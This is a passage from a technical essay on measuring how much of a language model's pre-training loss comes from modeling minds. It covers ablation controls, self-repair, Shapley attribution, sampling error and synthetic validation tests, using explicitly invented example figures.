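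The pattern of errors also suggests broader damage. Llama 3.1 8B's score barely changed on stories in which a character misjudges what is in a labeled container (from 68.5 to 67.0), but it fell from 94.5 to 69.0 on stories in which someone had told the character the truth. Many of the altered models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word and at MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Wu and colleagues trace the effect to rotary position encoding, which most of these models use to represent each token's position in the text. In Jamba, which doesn't use this method, they found no parameters whose alteration clearly lowered the test score. The altered parameters probably help a model locate information in a passage, which many tasks besides false-belief stories require.

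Two choices in the procedure make it unsuitable for estimating a share of the loss. Wu and colleagues tried many selection sizes and reported the one with the largest drop in test score, which exaggerates the typical effect. Their filter biases the estimate downward. If tracking beliefs lowered the loss on ordinary text, the parameters responsible would be sensitive for ordinary text, and the filter would tend to remove them from the selection.

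### Damage to other skills

Other attempts to find parts of a model that specialize in minds have had similar trouble. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a technique from brain imaging to select units (single numbers in a model's activations) that responded more strongly to one set of examples than to a contrasting set. They then disabled these units in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Disabling units with low activation sometimes hurt performance more than disabling the selected ones. On tests about minds, disabling units selected with mathematical examples often hurt performance more than disabling units selected with examples about minds.

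*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports more specific effects in 20 models, using the least active units as a control. Disabling the units selected for reasoning about minds had a similar effect on tests of entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are and what has happened to them. It didn't harm other abilities as consistently. To predict "desk" in the theater review from the previous section, the model must know both that Anna put the letters there and that she missed the move. If disabling one set of units destroys both abilities, the added loss on "desk" is an upper limit on the part that depends on Anna's belief.

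### Random parts of equal size

Disabling almost any part of a model raises its loss somewhat, so the effect is only meaningful when compared with the effect of disabling other parts of the same size. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar had an average effect of 5.34% on a grammar test, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units disabled, the effects were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the difference between selected and random units shrank from 4.4 points to 2.5. Without the random control, a researcher who disabled 5% of the units would attribute the whole effect to the selected units, although disabling random units had nearly as large an effect.

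Random parts should also match the selected ones in strength. In the study of false-belief parameters, changing an equal number of random parameters had almost no effect. But the selected parameters in the matrices that control attention were larger than those elsewhere, so overwriting them probably changed the model more than overwriting typical ones would. A stricter control would use random parameters of similar size from the same matrices.

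*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that setting a few outlier units to zero can greatly harm a model's performance, regardless of what those units contribute to the task. One alternative is to replace a unit's activation with its value on unrelated text, which keeps it within its normal range.

A gentler method is to erase a single concept. *LEACE* (2023) changes a model's activations just enough that no linear classifier can recover a given concept from them. The paper erased part of speech at every layer, from first to last, because a later layer could otherwise rebuild what had been erased earlier, and then measured how well the model predicted text. As a control, it erased random directions, which raised the reported prediction error by about 3% or less in six of seven models and by 10% in the other. *Decomposing the Depth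 Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same method on BERT, an older Google model, and also matches the random erasure to the concept erasure in energy. Erasing negation at layer 11 had an effect of 0.099 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.001 for the matched control.

The same procedure could measure how much the loss depends on author traits. A researcher would label texts by the writer's profession or political views, erase that trait at every layer of the model, and record the loss on each token of other text. Choosing texts to label is the hard part, because erasing "doctor" might also erase "text about medicine" unless the texts by doctors and by others cover the same subjects.

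### Backup mechanisms

Damage elsewhere in the model makes a part look more important than it is, while backup mechanisms make it look less important. When a researcher disables one attention head, later heads may partly compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, using 1 million tokens from its training corpus. For each head, it examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest. Compensation occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete.

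*Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguishes two mechanisms behind this in a small GPT-2 model that has to complete a sentence with the right name. Some backup heads start copying the name when the usual heads stop. Other heads normally lower the probability of a name that earlier heads have copied, and they lower it less when there is less copying. Two heads of this second kind accounted for 39% of the repair.

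Suppose a head that tracks what Anna knows lowers the loss on "desk" by 1 bit. If backup heads make up for 0.6 bits when that head is disabled, the measured effect is only 0.4 bits. Disabling the backup heads too would reveal the other 0.6 bits, but those heads may have other jobs, so the measurement could again include general damage to the model.

### Measuring the rise token by token

Averaging over a whole text hides which tokens suffered. Suppose 2% of tokens carry the label "mind-dependent", and disabling a part raises their loss by 0.60 bits and the loss on all other tokens by 0.10. The mean loss rises by

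0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.11 bits,

but the labeled tokens contribute only 0.012 of that. If the 0.10 bits reflect general damage that affects every token alike, the part specific to minds is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010 bits. Anyone who took the whole rise as the contribution of mind-tracking would overestimate it elevenfold.

The comparison tokens should resemble the labeled tokens in part of speech, position and original loss, because damage may affect a token the model predicted with probability 0.99 quite differently from one it predicted with probability 0.2. The subtraction also assumes that the labels are complete. If the annotators missed half of the mind-dependent positions, some of the rise in loss on the other tokens is the effect the researcher is trying to measure, and subtracting it makes the estimate too low.

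## Calculating a share and its margin of error

The rise in loss after an ablation and the fall in loss when a model learns who is writing are both measured in bits. To turn either into a share, a researcher has to decide what to count and what to divide by, then work out how wrong the result could be. Several searches of the research literature up to October 2026 found no published estimate of the share of pre-training loss that depends on modeling minds.

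The nearest published figures are the rises in loss that Wu and colleagues measured after altering parameters tied to false-belief tests. Loss mostly rose more in models where more parameters were altered. In four models, the reported setting altered 2 or 4 parameters per million in each matrix, and the loss changed by less than 0.05 bits. In eight others, it altered 26 to 50 per million, and the loss rose by 0.10 to 0.28 bits. Llama 3 8B's loss rose by 0.28 bits at 30 per million. The loss of Meta's instruction-tuned version did not rise at 2 per million, although its test score still fell by 9 points, compared with 13 for the original.

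Wu and colleagues also altered the sensitive parameters without excluding those that matter for ordinary text. The test scores fell again, but this time perplexity rose significantly. The added loss therefore depends at least as much on the researchers' settings and filter as on any skill, and a share based on it would too.

### One estimate from start to finish

All the inputs in this estimate are invented. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much of what a large model has learned comes from modeling minds. This is the achieved share, which is measured against a baseline. As in the first section, a unigram predictor loses 9.5 bits per token and the model loses 3.5, so the total reduction to divide is 6.0 bits per token. A token counts as mind-dependent if predicting it depends on what the writer or a character believes, wants or knows.

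1. Draw 1,000 positions at random from held-out text. Annotators who can't see the next word mark 80 of them, or 8%, as mind-dependent.
2. For each marked position, write a control version of the context that leaves out the information about the mind and keeps the subject, the names and the wording as far as possible.
3. Measure the model's loss on the next token after the control version and after the original. The difference is the saving at that position. Suppose it averages 0.50 bits.
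4. Multiply the fraction by the average saving. This gives 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.040 bits per token of text.
5. Divide by the total. The share is 0.040 / 6.0, or about 0.7%.

The researcher could instead sample positions in proportion to their loss, as in the labeling procedure described earlier. The researcher would then have to divide each token's loss reduction by that token's loss before averaging, because high-loss tokens would otherwise count twice.

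The table changes one choice at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Choice changed (invented figures) | Bits per token | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.040 | 6.0 | 0.7% |
| Count only tokens that depend on a character | 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| Use a baseline that counts short phrases | 0.040 | 1.5 | 2.7% |
| Use a cruder control, which also removes some surface cues | 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.072 | 6.0 | 1.2% |
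| Improvement share, where the small model saves 0.20 bits | 0.08 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.024 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Remaining share, where a perfect predictor saves 1.10 bits | 0.08 × (1.10 − 0.50) = 0.048 | 3.5 | 1.4% |

The largest share is 36 times the smallest, even though every row uses the same model and text and is calculated correctly. Using the phrase-counting baseline quadruples the share without changing how many bits the model saves by modeling minds. The last row also depends on how many bits a perfect predictor would save, which nobody can measure on real text.

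### Sampling error and disagreement

The simplest part of the margin of error comes from using only 1,000 positions. Each position counts as its measured saving if the annotators marked it and as zero if they didn't, and the average of these 1,000 numbers is 0.040 bits. Savings vary widely from token to token, and some are negative because the control version happened to suit the next word better. If the savings at marked positions have a standard deviation of 2 bits, the standard deviation over all 1,000 numbers is about 0.58. The standard error is then 0.58 / √1000, or 0.018 bits, and the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.076 bits, which corresponds to a share between 0.07% and 1.3%.

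With 20,000 positions the interval narrows to between 0.5% and 0.8%, but someone has to write control versions for about 1,600 contexts. Positions in the same document resemble one another, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. A researcher who takes several positions from each document should resample whole documents when calculating the interval.

A larger sample does not reduce disagreement over the labels. If 50 of the 1,000 positions were marked by both annotators and 120 by at least one, the share would be 0.4% by the first count and 1.0% by the second, assuming the same average saving. The researcher should report this range separately from the sampling interval, because only a clearer labeling criterion would shrink it.

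### Why overlapping skills have no single share

The calculation so far attributes a definite number of bits on each token to modeling minds. But most tokens depend on several skills, and the number of bits attributable to one skill depends on which others the model already has.

Michaud and colleagues give the example of a conversation between two physicists, where predicting the next word takes a good deal of physics. It may also help to model the speakers, including what each knows and is trying to show. Suppose skill A is the knowledge of physics and skill B is the ability to model the speaker. One token has these invented losses:

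| Skills the model has | Loss on the token, in bits |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 4 |
| A and B | 2 |

A alone saves 3 bits and B alone saves 2. Together they save 4 bits instead of 5, because the model can get one of the bits from either skill. B adds 1 bit if we count A first and 2 bits if we count B first, so its share of the 4 bits is either a quarter or a half. Better measurements wouldn't remove this ambiguity, because the table already gives every loss exactly.

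The Shapley average is the best-known way to choose one number. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together among its members. For skills, one lists every order in which the model could acquire them, records how much the loss falls when a given skill arrives in each order, and takes the average:

value of a skill = average over all orders of (loss just before adding it − loss just after).

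With two skills there are two orders, so A is worth (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 bits and B is worth (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 bits. The method's main attraction is that these shares add up to the 4 bits that the two skills save together. It also gives equal credit to two skills that contribute equally in every order, and none to a skill that never changes the loss.

The number of measurements grows quickly with the number of skills. Ten skills have 3.6 million possible orders, but the researcher only needs the loss for each of the 1,024 possible sets of skills. Most of those sets describe models that nobody knows how to build, such as one that can follow a character's beliefs but has no grammar.

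Some skills help each other. In the theater review, a model has to track where the letters are and what Anna knows about them. Suppose the loss on "desk" is 6 bits with neither skill, 5 with object tracking alone, 6 with belief tracking alone and 2 with both. Adding belief tracking first doesn't reduce the loss, because the model has no object for the belief to be about. Adding it last reduces the loss by 3 bits. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1.5 bits. Modeling the physicist has the same value, so the Shapley value alone doesn't show whether skills overlap or help each other.

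### When to report bounds

A researcher can also report the smallest and largest values a skill takes across all orders. The range is 1 to 2 bits for the physicist and 0 to 3 bits for Anna's belief.

The main argument for bounds is that there is no agreed list of skills, and the Shapley value of one skill depends on how finely the analyst divides the others. Suppose the analyst splits the knowledge of physics into two skills, formulas and vocabulary. If the model needs both before either helps, the value of modeling the speaker rises from 1.5 bits to 1.67. If either is enough, it falls to 1.33. The bounds stay at 1 and 2 bits in both cases. Bounds are also better when a decision depends on whether the share is above some level, since a lower bound above that level settles the question whatever order the skills are added in.

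An average over the possible orders is more useful when the parts have to add up, as in a table that divides the whole reduction in loss among named skills. In the physics example, the true total is 4 bits, but the values add up to 5 when each skill comes first and to 3 when each comes last. The quality of such a table depends on its list of skills, so the analyst should fix the list before measuring anything.

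In the worked estimate, the saving of 0.50 bits is the value of modeling a mind when that skill is added last, because the control version leaves the surface cues in place. Disabling part of a finished model also measures the value in last position, because the surface cues are still available. To estimate the value in first position, the researcher could give the model only the sentence that contains the token, then add a line stating what the character believes or who the writer is. If that line saved 1.50 bits on average, the total would be 0.12 bits per token and the share 2.0%. The researcher could then report a share between 0.7% and 2.0%, although with more than two skills, adding this one in the middle of the order can give a value outside that range.

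### Errors that affect every method

Labels, clusters and ablations have their own weaknesses, but several sources of error affect them all.

The size of the model is one source of error. Among the models tested in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, only the Olmo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved on false-belief passages toward the end of the first stage of pre-training. The main QDG and POLCA experiments used models more than a hundred times smaller. Their share for characters' beliefs would probably be close to zero, which would be little guide to the share in larger models. If the estimate keeps changing with size across a family of models, this error is present, so a researcher should report the share at several sizes. Even a clear trend may not extend to a model ten times larger if the skill first appears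 between the two sizes.

The number of clusters affects the result of any method that groups tokens before labeling them. It changed the slope of QDG's cluster sizes, and it affects a share even more, because a person labels each cluster as a whole. For example, with 400 clusters, "think" after "I" might have its own cluster of 30 tokens. With 100 clusters, those tokens might share a cluster with 170 other verbs that follow a pronoun, and the analyst would count either all 200 tokens as mind-dependent or none. To check for this problem, the analyst can repeat the analysis with 100, 200, 400 and 800 clusters and see whether the total for mind-dependent clusters stays roughly the same.

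Random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting parameters, probably matter more for rare skills than for common ones. Chang and colleagues' five runs ended with very similar losses on each token, but Michaud and colleagues saw more variation in their parity networks. The loss fell less regularly with network size than with the amount of data, and they suspect that the starting parameters influenced which subtasks each network learned. Their runs with different amounts of data all used the same seed and network size, so differences between seeds couldn't add noise there. If a model of a given size learns to track beliefs in half of its training runs, a single run will show either the full reduction in loss from that skill or none of it.

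A share given for "language" as a whole depends on the mixture of documents in the corpus. A skill at tracking characters might matter on 1% of tokens in web pages, 6% in novels and almost none in computer code. A researcher can show this by reporting the share for each kind of document, along with its proportion in the training data.

A researcher who takes the frequency of marked tokens from one study and the average saving per token from another can get the wrong product if the studies used different tokenizers. Suppose the name "Marguerite" depends on a character's belief, and one tokenizer keeps it whole while another splits it into three tokens. Nearly all of the saving falls on the first piece, because the other two are easy to predict once the first is known. Splitting the name therefore triples the number of marked tokens and cuts the average saving per token to a third. The product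 is the same under either tokenizer, but combining the frequency from one with the saving from the other can put it off by a factor of three. Counting in words or characters avoids the mismatch.

### The tail that clustering can't reach

Rare skills could be the largest source of error, and the quanta hypothesis allows a rough estimate of its size. An average QDG cluster held 25 of the 10,000 tokens, so a quantum needs a use frequency of at least 0.25% to fill one. With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, only the 24 most used quanta are used that often, and they account for about 27% of all use. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, about 34 quanta are, and they account for 75%. Quanta too rare to fill an average cluster would then account for between a quarter and three quarters of all use, depending on an exponent that researchers have not settled.

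Modeling minds may consist mostly of such rare skills. Recognizing that a reviewer is being ironic, that a chess commentator expects a blunder and that a character in a letter is lying could each need its own quantum and matter on very few tokens. Clustering would return a share near zero even if these skills added up to several percent of the loss. Annotators can mark a position as mind-dependent without having seen another one like it. A much higher share from labels than from clusters therefore suggests that rare skills account for a substantial part of the loss, although it could also mean that the annotators marked too many positions as mind-dependent.

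Larger samples would help only slowly. Under the same hypothesis with the Pythia exponent, ten times as many tokens would bring more than eight times as many quanta within reach, but the 180 or so added quanta would account for only about 12 more percentage points of use.

### Checks with a known answer

A method for estimating a share should first be tested on a share that the researcher already knows. Existing tests check the slope of the cluster sizes or the purity of the clusters, not the number of bits. In the addition experiment in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, 97.3% of the tokens in the best cluster involved a carry, but a cluster that pure can still leave out many carries. If the cluster contained only three quarters of all carries, counting carries by its size would give 0.75 / 0.973, or about 77% of the true number, and the estimated share of carrying would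 be nearly a quarter too low.

A corpus with artificial authors would be a closer test. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an encyclopedia with three types of author, where each article is written by one author according to their own beliefs. The experiment trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 generated documents of ten items each. A simple linear model could then identify the author from the network's internal activations.

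The share is easy to calculate in a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose there are two equally common types of author, and each document contains ten yes-or-no answers by one author. One type answers "yes" 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. A predictor that ignores the context has a loss of 1 bit per answer, or 10 bits per document. An ideal predictor, which infers the author's type from the answers so far, has a loss of 5.69 bits per document, so the total reduction in loss is 4.31 bits.

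Inferring the author accounts for the whole reduction in loss if it is counted first. But a much simpler predictor could expect each answer to match the previous one, which happens 82% of the time. Its loss would be 7.12 bits per document, and a full inference about the author would reduce that by only 1.43 bits. By that comparison, a third of the reduction depends on modeling the author. A researcher could train a model on such documents, run the whole estimation procedure on it, and check whether the result is close to 1.43 bits with the simple predictor as the control and 4.31 bits with no control.

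Researchers can run a similar test inside real text by planting a skill. They could put a made-up author's name at the top of some documents and later insert one of two made-up words, depending on the name. A model that ignores the name has a loss of 1 bit at that word, while a model that has learned the rule has almost none. With one such word per 1,000 tokens of training text, the skill lowers the average loss by about 0.001 bits per token. A method that gives 0.005 or misses the skill is unlikely to do better on real beliefs, which are much harder to isolate.

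### Repeat runs and agreement between methods

Synthetic tests are of little use for detecting errors that arise only in natural text. For those, the researcher can repeat the estimate with at least three models that differ only in their random seed, with a new sample of documents, and with new annotators. The spread among seeds shows how much the estimate depends on the training run, and the spread among annotators shows how much it depends on interpretation. If the two are averaged into one margin, readers can't tell which source of variation to reduce.

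Different methods should also give similar answers for the same criterion and the same model. Suppose the labeled estimate is 0.04 bits per token. If disabling a set of units raised the loss by 0.28 bits, the ablation probably also damaged the model more generally. If it raised the loss by only 0.01 bits, backup mechanisms might have hidden part of the effect, or the units might have covered only some of the relevant skills.

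Agreement between methods is weak evidence when they share a flaw. An annotating model and the model under study may overlook the same kind of irony, and two clustering methods can both miss the tail. The most useful comparison is between methods that go wrong in different ways, such as human labeling with a control context and ablation with matched random units. Since a researcher can adjust settings until two figures match, it is best to decide in advance how close the results must be. Agreement within a factor of two would already be an improvement, because the choices in the worked example changed the share by a factor of 36.

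### What a small or large share would imply

The share measures how much of the training pressure comes from modeling minds. If the remaining share is large, a model could still improve a lot by representing writers and characters better, and further training pushes it to do so. If the improvement share is large, much of what developers gain when they train a bigger model to lower the loss is a better model of people. If both shares are small, most progress in the loss comes from other skills, and a falling loss is poor evidence that models are understanding people better.

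Models can learn a skill even if it accounts for only a small share of the loss. Under the quanta hypothesis, a skill that helps on one token in 10,000 accounts for only 0.01% of the reducible loss, but it comes about 475th in the learning order, so any model with room for a few thousand quanta would have it. The 0.040 bits per token in the worked estimate also add up to 160 billion bits, or 20 gigabytes, over the 4 trillion tokens that Olmo 2 models train on, which is a strong incentive if the model has capacity to spare.

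The share also doesn't measure how much a skill matters in use. The loss weights each skill by how often it helps in the training corpus, and people use models on a different mixture of text. For example, an assistant advising someone about a quarrel with a friend needs to work out what both people believe to write almost every sentence of its reply. Post-training can make a model rely more on a skill that was rarely useful in pre-training. A large share wouldn't show that a model has adopted anyone's values, because a model can predict what a writer wants without wanting it.

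### The case for a large share and the case for a small one

One argument for a large share starts from the fact that a document usually has one author. *Language Models as Agent Models* argues that a reliable model must infer the likely author from the opening to predict the rest. The artificial encyclopedia shows that even a small network does this when the authors' beliefs are the only pattern in the text. The paper acknowledges that real authors write to achieve goals rather than list random facts, and that their beliefs are too complicated to express as a list of statements. A real model therefore has more to gain from understanding authors, but real text also contains many other cues, such as topic, genre and stock phrases, that could provide much of the same improvement in prediction.

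The case for a small share rests on a comparison of how well models and people predict text. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can. They attribute this to the amount of training data and to the models' stronger long-term memory of training examples and stronger short-term memory. People are presumably at least as good as these models at judging what a writer believes or wants, so if people still predict worse, the models' advantage must come mostly from memory and exposure to text.

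That argument applies to the gap between models and people. It doesn't establish how many bits both save by modeling minds. If a reader and a model each save 0.3 bits per token that way, the saving cancels out of the comparison but still counts in the achieved share, which measures the model against a unigram predictor. Oh and Linzen's explanation is more relevant to the improvement share for models that already predict better than people, because those models could still gain a lot from memory and little from modeling minds.

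An experiment could separate these possibilities by having people and a model predict the same words, some at positions that annotators have marked as mind-dependent and some at similar unmarked positions. If the model's advantage over people is about the same on both kinds of token, its gains from memory help everywhere, and we would learn little about minds from them. If the advantage shrinks or reverses on the marked tokens, people still know something there that the model doesn't. The size of a reversal, in bits, would be a minimum for how much the model has left to learn about minds there.
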